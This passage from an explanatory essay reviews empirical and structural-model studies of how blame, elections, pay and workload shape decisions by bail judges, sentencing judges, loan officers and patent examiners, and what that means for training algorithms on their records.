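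Like the earlier tests, this one cannot detect blame that falls equally on every release, because such blame changes a judge's release rate but not her ranking of defendants. If she fears headlines about only some defendants, her ranking will change and she will appear less skilled. This could explain why the study found that the less skilled judges became more likely to jail low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. But a judge reminded that a release can end up in the newspapers might do the same without changing her estimate of anyone's risk.

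A developer might want to train a system only on the most skilled judges' files. The study defines "high-skill" loosely, including any judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm is below 90%. Even a judge who ranks defendants well may have chosen her release rate out of fear.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Researchers can also test a decision aid by giving it to judges in randomly chosen cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports early results from such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risks that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond (a written promise to return).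 The judge saw the scores and recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit.

The early data cover 1,891 first arrests. Judges granted 705 signature bonds in each group.

| Per 100 defendants | Judge alone | Judge with the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4 | 21.3 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| Cash bail | 25.2 | 25.6 |

Nobody knows how many of the people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. But random assignment means that the share of all defendants who would do so should be the same in both groups. The second row is 0.7 higher with the assessment, so needless cash bail must be 0.7 lower. Adding the drop of 1.1 in the first row gives about 1.7 fewer errors per 100 defendants after rounding, far too small a difference to distinguish from chance. In the published version of the 2024 preprint,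 Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analyzed slightly updated data more fully and also found no significant improvement.

In the trial, judges always made the final decision, but the assessment's recommendation is known for every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore calculate bounds on how the assessment would have performed alone, much like the earlier bounds for missing outcomes. These bounds require overlap only in who received the assessment, which the trial guaranteed, not in the judges' decisions. Following every recommendation would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's own decisions. The same was true of Llama 3, a now outdated language model that the researchers gave the same facts.

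Whether the judge is preferable overall depends on how bad a needless cash bail is relative to a signature bond followed by misconduct. For new crimes, the data favour the judge if the needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad. In the 2024 preprint, the figures are 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. If we treat cash bail as detention, these ratios correspond to decision thresholds of about 64%, 62% and 26%. Below these ratios, the data don't settle whether the judge is better. Someone has to supply the ratio in any case.

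The Wisconsin comparison did not hold release rates equal, so these results may not contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm. The assessment recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge alone imposed it in 25%. Some of the extra needless bail could therefore come from a strict cut-off, which partly reflected the county's tolerance for misconduct, rather than from poor ranking.

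Poor ranking of defendants by risk probably contributed too. The final results in Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, show modest changes in bail decisions but no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. New crimes occurred in 28% of cases with the assessment and 27% without it. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the scores did a poor job of distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk defendants in Dane County, and that bail itself deterred few people. They estimate that the bail decision would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants.

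If that is right, the error count is flawed as an objective because it treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if they would commit the same crime after paying bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what would happen under both options, which would take stronger assumptions to study.

### When people respond to the new rule

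A rule can do well on old records and badly in use because people react to it. This is the Lucas critique mentioned earlier. Patterns estimated under one policy partly reflect how people responded to that policy, so they may not hold under another. If the invented lender adopted the volatile rule, applicants with steady jobs might learn to submit only the bank statements that make their incomes look irregular. The lender would then approve people quite unlike applicants 5 and 6.

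Decision-makers react as well. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models a judge or doctor who treats a recommendation as a default and fears the consequences of departing from it. In this model, the recommendation changes the person's incentives as well as their information. Albright finds evidence of such an effect among bail judges in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. A trial like Dane County's captures such reactions if they appear while it is running, but it could miss slower ones, such as prosecutors changing the charges they file once every case has a score.

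In machine learning, performative prediction is the study of predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. Suppose a lender charges higher interest when it forecasts more defaults, and the higher payments cause more defaults. Suppose also that a forecast of f leads to an actual default rate of 10% + 0.5f. A forecast of 10% then leads to 15% defaults. Retraining raises the forecast to 15%, which leads to 17.5% defaults, and with further retraining both rates approach 20%. At 20%, the model correctly predicts the default rate it helped cause, so retraining no longer changes the forecast, but 20% isn't necessarily a good result. If raising the forecast by one percentage point raised the default rate by more than one point, each retraining would instead move the forecast further from the value at which the two rates match.

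*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) adds selective labels to this problem. In one of its examples, every applicant would repay, and nobody reacts to the model. The model is too simple to rate one group higher without rating the other lower, and it starts by slightly favouring a group that makes up 10% of applicants. Retraining would remove this preference if the lender saw everyone's outcomes. But the lender sees outcomes only for accepted applicants, all of whom are in the favoured group, so retraining increases the preference to the highest value allowed.

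As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues have the lender estimate a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying and train its model against the worst case in that range. They prove a limit on how far this model can be from the stable one that complete data would produce. The limit tightens as the lender rejects fewer people or narrows the ranges. In their lending experiments, the method performed almost as well as retraining with complete outcomes. However, a lender that knows little about rejected applicants would need wide ranges, which would loosen the limit.

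Retraining also leaves the lender's original objective unchanged. A lender that retrains on early defaults could settle on a stable model that rejects volatile applicants, and each new set of records would show that its borrowers rarely default early.

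## Observing the same decision-makers when their incentives change

Comparing the same judge's decisions from times when fear of blame was stronger and weaker can sometimes reveal that fear, even when all judges share it and comparing them with one another cannot. Researchers have made such comparisons for judges, patent examiners and loan officers whose pay, workload or job security changed.

### What a change reveals

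Suppose someone makes the same kind of decision first under regime 0 and then under regime 1, where a regime is a set of rules about pay, assessment or tenure. For cases with recorded facts x, let L_k(x) be the log-odds of a decision under regime k, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. With two options, the softmax rule gives

L_k(x) = v(x) + λ b_k(x).

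Here v(x) is what the decision is worth to the person apart from the incentive, b_k(x) is the size of the incentive, for example in dollars, and λ is the weight the person gives to each dollar. Subtracting one regime from the other gives

L_1(x) − L_0(x) = λ[b_1(x) − b_0(x)].

The value term has dropped out, so the difference shows only how strongly the person responds to the incentive. To recover v(x), the analyst needs either a regime with no incentive, where the log-odds are v(x), or the size of the incentive in both regimes.

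Take the doctor in the hospital with the overflow ward, who admits 88% of a certain kind of patient, which is a log-odds of 2. Suppose the hospital pays $300 for each admission, then cuts the fee to $200, and admissions fall to 82%, a log-odds of 1.5. The $100 cut lowered the log-odds by 0.5, so λ is 0.005 per dollar and the original fee was worth 1.5. That leaves 0.5 for v, so without a fee the doctor would admit 62% of these patients. The earlier calculation gave the same figure but had to assume what the fee was worth to the doctor. (The two-environment theorem described earlier works the other way round, keeping the reward fixed while the surroundings change.)

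Unlike a fee, blame has no listed amount. Suppose a judge jails 50% of a certain kind of defendant just after an election and 62% just before the next one. The log-odds rise by 0.5, but estimating what the judge would do without any blame also requires knowing how much of it remains just after an election.

| Blame just after an election, relative to just before | Effect of blame on the log-odds just before | Share the judge would jail without blame |
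|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 50% |
| Half as much | 1.0 | 38% |
| Four-fifths as much | 2.5 | 12% |

All three rows fit the record equally well. The steadier the fear, the more the observed change understates it.

The subtraction also assumes that v and λ are the same in both regimes. If they are not, the difference between regimes is

[v_1(x) − v_0(x)] + [λ_1 b_1(x) − λ_0 b_0(x)].

The first bracket is nonzero if the cases differ in ways not recorded in the file, or if the decision-maker examines them less carefully, because v depends on predictions as well as values.

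### Sentencing as elections approach

Trial judges in 39 American states must periodically stand for election, and the pressure to please voters presumably grows as the election approaches. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, measured the effect on sentencing in Pennsylvania, where sitting judges face a yes-or-no retention vote every ten years. They studied 22,095 sentences from the 1990s for aggravated assault, rape and robbery, adjusting for the recommended sentence, the defendant, the type of conviction and the year.

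Judges about to face the vote chose sentences an estimated 2.9 months longer than the same judges did at the start of a term. The estimate was 4.3 months when judges were also compared with one another. Both figures describe the sentence a judge would choose if statutes set no limits. The effect is large relative to the median sentence of about 12 months.

Huber and Gordon attribute 1,818 to 2,705 years of extra prison time in these cases to the elections. Their estimate assumes that judges feel no electoral pressure on the first day of a term, as in the top row of the table. They consider it conservative, partly because a judge with life tenure might be even more lenient. They also note that if sentences had stayed level throughout the term, judges might have been either ignoring voters or always obeying them.

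Retiring judges come closer to showing how judges sentence without the incentive of re-election. *Crime, Punishment, and Politics* (Berdejó and Yuchtman, 2012) studied Washington State, where judges face election every four years. In 18,447 cases of assault, murder, rape and robbery, sentences were 6.8 months longer at the end of a judge's political cycle than at the beginning, about 10% of the average sentence. Judges also went above the guideline range 3 percentage points more often, which explains much of the increase in sentence length. Among judges in their last term before retirement, sentences did not rise significantly. The same judges had become harsher before elections in earlier terms, so the difference is not because they had never responded to voters.

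This is good evidence that elections cause the cycle, but it does not show how long sentences would be without elections, because the test measures only the trend within the final term. To estimate v, an analyst would want to compare the length of final-term sentences with those the same judge gave early in previous terms. That comparison would still be imperfect, because some judges may decide to retire only partway through a term, and others may keep habits they formed while they still needed votes.

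Berdejó and Yuchtman checked several other things that could change with the electoral calendar. Cases sentenced shortly before and shortly after the end of a cycle had similar defendants and guideline ranges. Cases took about five days longer to reach sentencing at the end of the cycle, a difference that chance could easily produce, so there was little sign that lawyers or judges were rescheduling them. The most convincing check uses the date when the pressure ends. Of 456 judges' filings for re-election, only 39 led to a contested primary, and an unchallenged judge is safe once the filing deadline passes in late July. Sentences from these judges fell at the end of July. The elections for governor and attorney general can't explain that drop, because they take place in November of the same year.

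Prosecutors' incentives could be harder to rule out outside Washington, which elects its prosecutors and judges in different years. *Prosecutor Politics* (2021) estimates that a district attorney's election year affects prison admissions about as much as moving from the 50th to the 80th percentile of sentencing intensity among prosecutors in the same state. Where both elections fall in the same year, a developer with only the court's files could easily attribute the prosecutor's response to the judge.

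Lawyers can also anticipate an election. Huber and Gordon suggest that defence lawyers might try to delay sentencing until after the vote while prosecutors try to bring it forward, and that defendants might accept harsher plea bargains from a judge who will soon face the voters. They argue that this behaviour would still show that elections matter. That is right, but it would change which cases the judge decides, so the difference between regimes would no longer measure the judge's own response.

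Sudden changes give people less time to prepare. Gordon (2024) reviews research finding that other judges' average sentences rose by around 30% after the announcement of a campaign to recall a California judge over a sentence that many people thought too lenient. The review also covers a 1996 reform in North Carolina, which had elected certain trial judges statewide and rotated them among districts. Once each district elected its own, the same judges became relatively more lenient in liberal districts and harsher in conservative ones. These judges answered to voters both before and after the reform, but to different electorates.

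### Whether the earlier or the later sentences are the distorted ones

If the goal is to recover the public's values, the earlier, more lenient sentences may be the distorted ones. Berdejó and Yuchtman report that 82.8% of respondents in national surveys from 1972 to 2006 thought their local courts were not harsh enough. They do not claim to know which sentences are better for society. Gordon adds that if judges are thought too lenient early in their terms, more frequent elections could solve the problem.

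Huber and Gordon give a reason to doubt that electoral pressure reflects what voters would want if they knew more. As with bail, voters hear mostly about leniency that went wrong. In an experiment they cite, nearly everyone who read a newspaper account of a sentence wanted a harsher one, but a much smaller proportion of those who read a detailed account of the court proceedings thought the sentence too lenient. The pressure also led judges throughout the sample, even the most punitive, to give longer sentences near an election. If judges were matching their constituents' views, we might expect some of them to become more lenient.

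Appointed judges respond to whoever controls their jobs, too. Harvey and Yntiso (2021), in *Judicial Accountability and Racial Disparity in Criminal Appeals*, studied New York appeal judges, who need the governor to reappoint them and must also win re-election to remain eligible. In about 38,000 opinions from 2003 to 2017, judges were 13% less likely to vote for the defendant in a reappointment year. Where the defendant's race could be identified, the drop appeared only in appeals by Black defendants before all-white panels, where the likelihood fell by about half. Re-election had no further effect, but it came in years when reappointment was also due, so the study could not measure the effect of re-election alone.

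Gordon cites evidence from Kansas that judges' racial bias grows as an election approaches, and considers this a clear argument against electing judges. A developer could treat such a pattern as an artifact of incentives without first deciding how long sentences should be.

### When the incentive changes effort

Incentives can affect how well people decide as well as which way they lean. Harvey and Yntiso report that Elliott Ash and Bentley MacLeod (2015) found that state supreme court judges who keep their seats through contested elections issue fewer and worse decisions in re-election years. One reason could be that campaigning takes time. If so, an election-year opinion may differ from an earlier one because the judge spent less time on the law, and it would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference to fear of voters.

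Comparing judges under different retention rules can also mislead, because the judges' incentives can affect which cases they hear. Harvey and Yntiso explain that if appeal judges have a strong incentive to rule against defendants, trial judges may avoid borderline acquittals and defence lawyers may not bother to appeal borderline convictions. The appeal court then sees fewer cases in which its incentive could change the result. A study could therefore find the smallest effect in the court with the strongest incentive. To avoid this problem, Harvey and Yntiso compared the same judges in different years.

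Patent examiners give a cleaner example of a change in effort. The US patent office gives examiners less time per application as they rise through the grades. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were below average in quality.

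An examiner needs a reason to refuse a patent, such as an earlier invention that already contains the idea, and finding one takes time. An examiner who dislikes bad patents just as much as before will therefore grant more of them when given less time. In the formula, the promotion changes v(x) because the examiner knows less about each application. An analyst who assumed that v was constant would wrongly conclude that promoted examiners had more to gain from granting patents. Experience also grows over a career, but gradually, while a promotion cuts the time allowance on a particular date. A promotion can bring other sudden changes, though, such as more independence from supervisors.

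### Varying loan officers' pay

Researchers can change the incentive themselves in an experiment instead of waiting for a promotion or an election. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) recruited loan officers from Indian commercial banks to judge old applications for small-business loans. The researchers knew which borrowers had repaid, but the officers did not. The researchers randomly assigned pay schemes and analysed 14,369 decisions by 193 officers. The approval rates below combine the 71% baseline with the estimated effect of each scheme.

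| Scheme | Pay if the loan is repaid | Pay if it defaults | Pay for declining | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 rupees | 0 | 10 | 71% |
| Penalty for default | 50 | −100 | 0 | 67% or slightly more |
| Bonus for every loan | 20 | 20 | 0 | 79% |
| Bonus for repaid loans | 50 | 0 | 0 | 81% |
| Larger bonus for repaid loans | 100 | 0 | 0 | 84% |

Because these incentives are in rupees, we can roughly check whether λ is constant. In each session, four of the six applications came from borrowers who had repaid. If officers expected that proportion, approving a loan was worth about 3 rupees more than declining it under the baseline, 20 under the bonus for every loan, and 33 and 67 under the two bonuses for repaid loans. The log-odds of approval rise by about 0.026 per rupee between the first two of these schemes, but by only about 0.006 between the last two.

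An analyst who had seen only the two largest bonuses and assumed a constant λ would predict 78% approvals under the baseline, not 71%. The calculation for the doctor could have the same error, because the doctor might care more or less about the last $100 of a fee than about the first. So knowing the incentive in both regimes is enough only if the analyst also knows how the response changes with the size of the incentive.

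The schemes also affected effort. Under the bonuses that carried no penalty, officers spent 5% to 14% less time on each file. When defaults cost them money, they spent about as long as under the baseline but opened more sections of the file, and they bought more information in sessions where they had to pay for it. The penalty lowered approvals by at most 4 points, but the loans that officers approved earned the bank about $180 more each. The change in approvals therefore understates the penalty's effect, much of which was on *which* applicants got loans. Paying officers the same amounts three months later largely removed the extra effort.

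Officers also rated each applicant's risk before deciding. The ratings did not bind them, yet both bonuses for repaid loans led to more favourable ratings, and the larger bonus had about twice the effect. Perhaps the officers convinced themselves of what was profitable to believe, or perhaps they wanted their ratings to match their decisions. In either case, a developer who asked them for risk estimates to separate their beliefs from their values would get estimates influenced by the bonus.

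An officer interested only in the money would have approved every application under all three bonus schemes, since declining paid nothing. Officers still declined between 16% and 21% of applications. Cole and colleagues suggest that they may have worried about their careers or taken satisfaction in lending money well. Satisfaction in lending well is close to an intended preference, but career concern is another incentive, which the researchers had not set.

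### An algorithm that takes some of the blame

A court can weaken an incentive without changing anyone's pay or tenure. Albright studied a Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011. A court employee would telephone a judge soon after an arrest to discuss bail, and could mention the defendant's rating of low, moderate or high risk from a checklist of risk factors. The law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate, but did not change how the checklist worked. A judge could override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk".

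New information would change p, the predicted chance of misconduct, while a lower penalty for error would reduce B. If the judge already knows the risk rating, a recommendation based on that rating shouldn't change p. But the recommendation may reduce B, because a judge who follows it can blame the legislature if the defendant commits a crime. Suppose the exposed judge's B falls from 5 to 2, with D still at 3 and C at 10. The threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.25, so the judge now releases a defendant with a 22% risk, even though the judge's estimate of that risk hasn't changed.

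In about 131,000 cases, the rate of release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, initially 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Albright also compared cases just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Before the law, defendants just below the line were 6.5 points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Afterwards, the gap was 12.7 points. That 6.2-point increase is about 40% of the 16% rate just above the line.

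However, the law also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which had previously been optional, so some judges may have received new information. Albright estimated how many by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation doesn't. After the law, crossing that line changed the rate of release without money bail by 9.9 points, about 2 points more than before. If judges who had ignored the ratings responded like the others once they had to consider them, judges had already been using the ratings in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the other 20% gives an effect of 30% to 40% for cases near the moderate–high line. Albright also examined people facing minor charges who had none of the listed risk factors. A judge would learn little about them from a "low" rating, but release without money bail still rose by about 15 points.

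This is strong evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk. The study did not measure blame, so it's less clear that blame was the cause. A recommendation from the legislature also tells judges what the institution wants, and a conscientious judge might follow it without worrying about press criticism. In that case the law changed the judge's v, or at least the judge's view of the job. Having to give even a short reason for an override may also have discouraged some judges. The summary on the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's website is suitably broad, with Albright describing the results as consistent with a change in "the cost of certain decisions". An analyst could test for blame by checking whether the recommendation had a larger effect on judges about to face an election.

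By contrast, a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reported that reforms using risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little to no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools' recommendations. Judges can excuse more people from money bail without much change in incarceration rates, since some of those people would have paid it and gone home anyway.

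Even if the whole effect came from blame, the recommendation may have removed only part of blame's influence. If we treat the cases as alike, the rise from 31% to 46% adds 0.64 to the log-odds of release without money bail. If the recommendation removed all of blame's influence, Kentucky's judges would, by their own preferences, require money from 54% of these defendants. If it removed half, they would require it from about 38%.

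## Models that estimate values and incentives together

When nobody knows how much of an incentive a reform removed, as with blame in Kentucky, economists sometimes use structural estimation. The analyst describes the person's decision problem in equations, with one term for what the person values and another for what the institution rewards, and finds the parameters that best reproduce the recorded decisions. The analyst then sets the reward term to zero to predict what the person would do without the incentive.

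Choices alone can't separate the values term from the incentives term, because any amount could move from one to the other without changing the decisions. A structural model helps separate them by adding other evidence, such as election results or a pay schedule, and by assuming how each term works. Economists have estimated such models for trial judges in Kansas and for US patent examiners.

### Elected and appointed judges in Kansas

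In 17 of Kansas's judicial districts, the governor appoints trial judges, and voters later decide in a yes-or-no vote whether to keep them. In the other 14, judges win and defend their seats in competitive elections. Both groups serve four-year terms and apply the same state law. *Turnover and Accountability of Appointed and Elected Judges* (Lim 2008), a working paper that led to a published study in 2013, uses this arrangement to separate judges' preferences from their wish to keep their seats.

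The two groups face very different risks. Voters did not remove a single appointed judge between 1980 and 2006, but 15.6% of the elected judges who ran again in 2000 lost. The groups also sentence differently. State guidelines set a minimum, standard and maximum jail term for each type of case, and Lim sorted sentences into five categories from harsh to lenient. Appointed judges' sentences hardly differed between conservative and liberal districts. Elected judges chose the most lenient category 2.8% of the time in conservative districts and 41.3% of the time in liberal ones. ("Liberal" is relative in Kansas. A district qualifies if Democrats average more than 49% of the two-party vote for governor and 38% for president.)

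Lenient sentencing in liberal districts could mean that elected judges are giving voters what they want in order to stay in office, or that those districts elect lenient people. The sentences alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The ideal sentence and the seat on the bench

The judge in Lim's model has a preferred way of sentencing but also considers how each choice affects the chance of re-election. The judge can also leave the bench, and decides whether to stay by comparing the value of the seat, the chance of keeping it and the other careers available.

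A simplified version shows how the parts fit together. Let s be the sentence in months, z the judge's ideal sentence, P(s) the chance of re-election, and W the stake, meaning how much better off the judge is with the seat than with the next best career. The judge chooses s to maximise

−(s − z)² + P(s) × W.

Suppose that in a conservative district each extra month raises the chance of re-election by 2 percentage points. The best choice is then s = z + 0.01W.

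| | Ideal sentence | Stake | Sentence chosen | Sentence with life tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with poor prospects elsewhere | 20 | 400 | 24 | 20 |
| Judge with a law firm waiting | 20 | 200 | 22 | 20 |

An analyst who knows the stakes can infer that each extra 200 units adds two months to the sentence. Extrapolating to a stake of zero then gives the ideal sentence, 20 months. This only works if the two judges have the same ideal on average. If the judge who has a law firm job waiting is a former defence lawyer with an ideal of 18 months, he will choose 20, and the same calculation will give 16 months as the ideal for both judges, which is lower than either judge's actual ideal.

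Lim estimated the full model on 243 judges who had joined the bench since 1976, choosing the values that made their recorded behaviour most probable. Three kinds of evidence do most of the work:

| Part of the model | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| How sentences affect re-election | Election results of judges with different sentencing records |
| The stake in re-election | Career histories and decisions to leave the bench |
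| The preferred sentence | Sentencing that the stake does not explain |

Election results can mislead about what voters prefer. Judges who feel insecure may sentence harshly to keep their seats, so harsh judges could lose often even if voters like harsh sentences. Lim deals with this by using judges' career histories, which affect how much a judge has at stake in an election but which voters would find hard to look up. The assumption that voters don't know these histories is reasonable for most of a judge's working life, though a former prosecutor may well mention that job in campaign leaflets.

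Judges who expect to lose may also retire before the election. Suppose ten lenient judges reach the end of their terms and five of them would lose. If four of those five retire, there is one defeat in six races instead of five in ten, and leniency looks much safer than it is. Modelling the decision to retire corrects for this if the model is accurate.

The estimates support both electoral incentives and judges' own preferences as explanations of the gap between districts. In conservative districts, lenient sentencing greatly reduced an elected judge's chance of re-election. Voters in liberal districts preferred leniency, but sentences had a smaller effect on their votes. Elected judges' preferences also varied widely, while those of appointed judges clustered around the standard sentence.

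Lim then changed the rules inside the model. With life tenure, elected judges in liberal districts would give about half as many of the most lenient sentences, reducing the share from 41.3% to roughly 21%. Lenient sentences would become more common in conservative districts. Elected judges would still sentence very differently from appointed ones, because their preferences differ. In a second simulation, appointed judges who had to run in competitive elections moved towards their local voters' views, but the gap between districts was much smaller than among elected judges.

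### Pressure that carries voters' values

About half of the leniency in liberal districts, and some of the harshness in conservative ones, comes from electoral incentives rather than the judges' own values. The life-tenure calculation removes both, which suits a developer who wants to learn the judges' values. If the developer wants to learn what the public wants, the correction could make the record worse, because it removes part of what voters achieved by holding elections.

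Evidence from Kansas supports the second view better than evidence from Pennsylvania, where judges across the whole sample became harsher before elections. In Kansas, electoral pressure favours either leniency or harshness, depending on which the local voters prefer.

However, pressure can push sentences in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In the simplified example, both judges share an ideal and answer to the same voters, yet one gives 24 months and the other 22. The difference comes entirely from whether a law firm wants to hire them, so voters' values can't explain it. If well-informed local voters would choose 23 months, the first sentence is too long and the second too short.

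Voters also reward and punish judges for things other than sentencing. Lim found that party and the political climate significantly affected elected judges' chances of reelection, and that political swings affected Republicans considerably more. A judge who loses in a bad year for their party may not have sentenced people in a way voters dislike.

A structural model partly avoids these problems because it estimates how voters respond to sentences separately from how judges respond to voters. An analyst interested in the public's values could study the voters' response directly. That response would still reflect only what voters know about sentencing, and a vote for or against a judge is a crude way to express a view on the right term for a burglary.

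Removing the re-election term does not remove the voters' influence either, because voters also choose the elected judges. If they tend to pick candidates who share their views, the judges' "own" preferences already contain some of the public's. A developer who wanted to exclude local opinion altogether would have to correct for this selection as well as for re-election pressure. Using the appointed judges' files instead would introduce a different selection effect, since governors chose those judges.

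The relevant public could also be the whole state. Kansas law sets a standard sentence for each category of case, and appointed judges mostly stay close to it. Elected judges depart from it in ways that vary by district, as the law allows. Someone who thinks the same offence should bring the same sentence throughout Kansas will regard the local pressure as a distortion even if it matches local opinion.

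### How the patent office rewards its examiners

An analyst studying the US patent office can look up the examiners' incentive. A patent application lists independent claims, each describing something the applicant wants exclusive rights to. The examiner searches earlier inventions and decides whether each claim is new enough. If the examiner rejects the application, the applicant can either give up or narrow the claims and try again.

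Examiners earn 2 credits for granting an application in the first round. If they reject it, they earn 1.25 credits, and the second round brings the other 0.75 however it ends. If the applicant then files a request for continued examination, the next two rounds together are worth 1.75 credits, and each later pair is worth 1.5. The office also divides the credits by a factor that rises with seniority. An examiner at grade GS-12 on the federal pay scale gets the full 2 credits for a first-round grant, while one at GS-14 gets about 1.6.

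Matcham and Schankerman (2023), in *Screening Property Rights for Innovation*, combined this schedule with a model of the negotiation. An examiner who grants an application receives

g − θR,

where g is the number of credits and R is the share of the claims that the examiner believes should fail. θ is the examiner's intrinsic motivation, the personal cost of granting a patent in which every claim is invalid. An examiner who rejects the application receives the credits for rejection plus the expected value of continuing, less a small cost for the extra round.

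For a typical GS-12 examiner in one technology area, θ is worth 2.25 credits and an extra round subtracts about 0.05. Suppose an application has three claims, one of which is invalid, and the applicant would correct that claim after a rejection. In the model, credits earned in the next round count for 95% of face value, so rejecting now and granting later is worth 1.25 − 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.75, or about 1.91 credits.

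| | Typical motivation | No motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Grant now | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Reject, then grant the corrected application | 1.91 | 1.91 |

The typical examiner rejects the application, whereas one who cares only about credits and effort grants it. Because Matcham and Schankerman know the credits, they don't have to estimate g. They infer θ from how often examiners reject applications that credits and effort alone would lead them to grant.

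They also needed a measure of validity, so they used software to turn the text of each claim into a list of numbers and calculated its distance, from 0 to 1, from the closest claim in any earlier patent. A claim is valid in the model if this distance exceeds a threshold of about 0.5. Their data cover around 55 million decisions on 20 million claims from 2010 to 2015. They simulated the negotiations with different values of θ and the other unknowns until the results resembled the record on 40 measures, including grant rates by round and seniority, the variation in examiners' rejection rates, and the share of granted patents with an invalid claim.

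### Switching off motivation and credits

Patent applicants routinely ask for too much. *How well does patent screening work?* (Phillips and Schankerman, 2026) reports that 81% of claims start below the threshold. This is the latest figure, from a January 2026 revision accepted by Econometrica. Negotiation removes most of the excess. In the 2023 version, 7% of granted claims were invalid, and about one in five granted patents contained at least one.

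Matcham and Schankerman then reduced every examiner's motivation to 15% of its estimated level. In a separate experiment, they removed all credits after the first round.

| | Granted in the first round | Granted patents with an invalid claim | Abandoned applications with a valid claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated model | 11.5% | 18.8% | 36.5% |
| Motivation cut to 15% | 30.2% | 89.3% | 22.4% |
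| No credits after the first round | 11.5% | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| Both changes | 32.8% | 88.9% | 17.7% |

Cutting motivation more than quadruples the share of granted patents with an invalid claim, while removing the later credits has almost no effect. The 2026 account draws the same contrast. If that account is right, a system trained on examiners' decisions would learn mostly from people trying to apply the office's standard, and the credit scheme would be a minor source of artifacts.

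The experiment with credits, though, changes only the reward for one application. Examiners also have to meet quarterly credit targets, which give them a reason to finish one file and start the next. The model leaves those targets out, a limitation Matcham and Schankerman acknowledge. Their result therefore doesn't show that examiners would behave the same way if the office abolished or doubled the targets.

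Lowering motivation in the experiment also makes examiners worse at judging how new a claim is. The model assumes that less motivated examiners search less thoroughly and so overestimate a claim's novelty, on average by a proportion of 1/θ, where θ measures motivation in the model's own units and is about 50 for the typical junior examiner. Cutting θ to 15% of its original value raises that examiner's average error from 2% to 13%. A claim with a true distance of 0.45 then looks like 0.51, just above the threshold, so the examiner can grant it believing it qualifies. Some of the rise to 89.3% must therefore come from examiners who fail to notice bad claims rather than from examiners who notice and don't care. Matcham and Schankerman chose the formula for this error because it had the properties they wanted, and did not estimate it from data on searches.

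The model improves on testing a new rule against old files because it allows applicants to react. In the model, if the office permitted only two rounds, half of inventors would not apply, and the rest would almost stop exaggerating their claims. The share of granted patents with an invalid claim would fall to 11.9%, but 56.1% of abandoned applications would contain a valid claim.

### Another reading of promotions

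Examiners grant more patents after promotions that cut their time per application, and Frakes and Wasserman attributed this jump to less careful work. Matcham and Schankerman object that the jump alone doesn't show whether the cause is the reward scheme, the examiner's motivation (θ) or the value of the examiner's time. They estimate that θ is about 42% lower for the typical senior examiner than for the typical junior. They suggest that examiners become jaded, and that this outweighs the tendency of the least motivated to leave for better-paid private work. On this reading, senior examiners grant more patents partly because they care less about the office's standard.

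The explanation that examiners become jaded doesn't fit the timing well. That presumably happens over years, but the same examiners' grants jumped when they were promoted. The structural model's comparison of juniors and seniors can't show whether motivation falls on a particular date.

A shortage of time could also appear in the model as a lack of motivation, because the model has no separate term for the hours an examiner spends searching and ties missed inventions to θ. Suppose a promoted examiner cares as much as ever but has less time, so she overlooks an earlier patent and grants the application. The model can account for the grant by lowering her θ. Its estimate of her values would then include an effect of the office's time limits, which the model was meant to separate from her values.

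### What the split depends on

In both studies, the value term absorbs every influence that the incentive term leaves out. A Kansas judge with life tenure could still fear hostile press coverage, and the model would include the response to that fear in the judge's preferred sentence. Likewise, an examiner's 2.25 credits could be 1.5 of conscience and 0.75 of worry about a supervisor's opinion. Matcham and Schankerman consider career concerns unlikely to matter much, since the office rarely reviews decisions at random and attaches no explicit punishment to those reviews. That reduces the worry, but an examiner can care about a supervisor's opinion without expecting a formal penalty.

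The two models also treat values differently. In the Kansas model, a judge can have any ideal sentence, so the estimates can show what judges want. Matcham and Schankerman instead define an examiner's intrinsic motivation as agreement with the agency's mission, which is to grant the rights that the law prescribes. Their model measures how strongly examiners hold to that standard, but not whether they hold a different one. An examiner who sincerely believed that small inventors deserve more generous treatment, and acted on that belief, would appear to have weak motivation.

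The standard comes partly from the examiners' decisions. For each examiner, Matcham and Schankerman found the smallest distance among the claims the examiner had granted. They took the highest of these minimums in each technology area as the true threshold, assuming that the most motivated examiner never knowingly grants an invalid claim. If that examiner is stricter than the law requires, the model will label some valid patents invalid.

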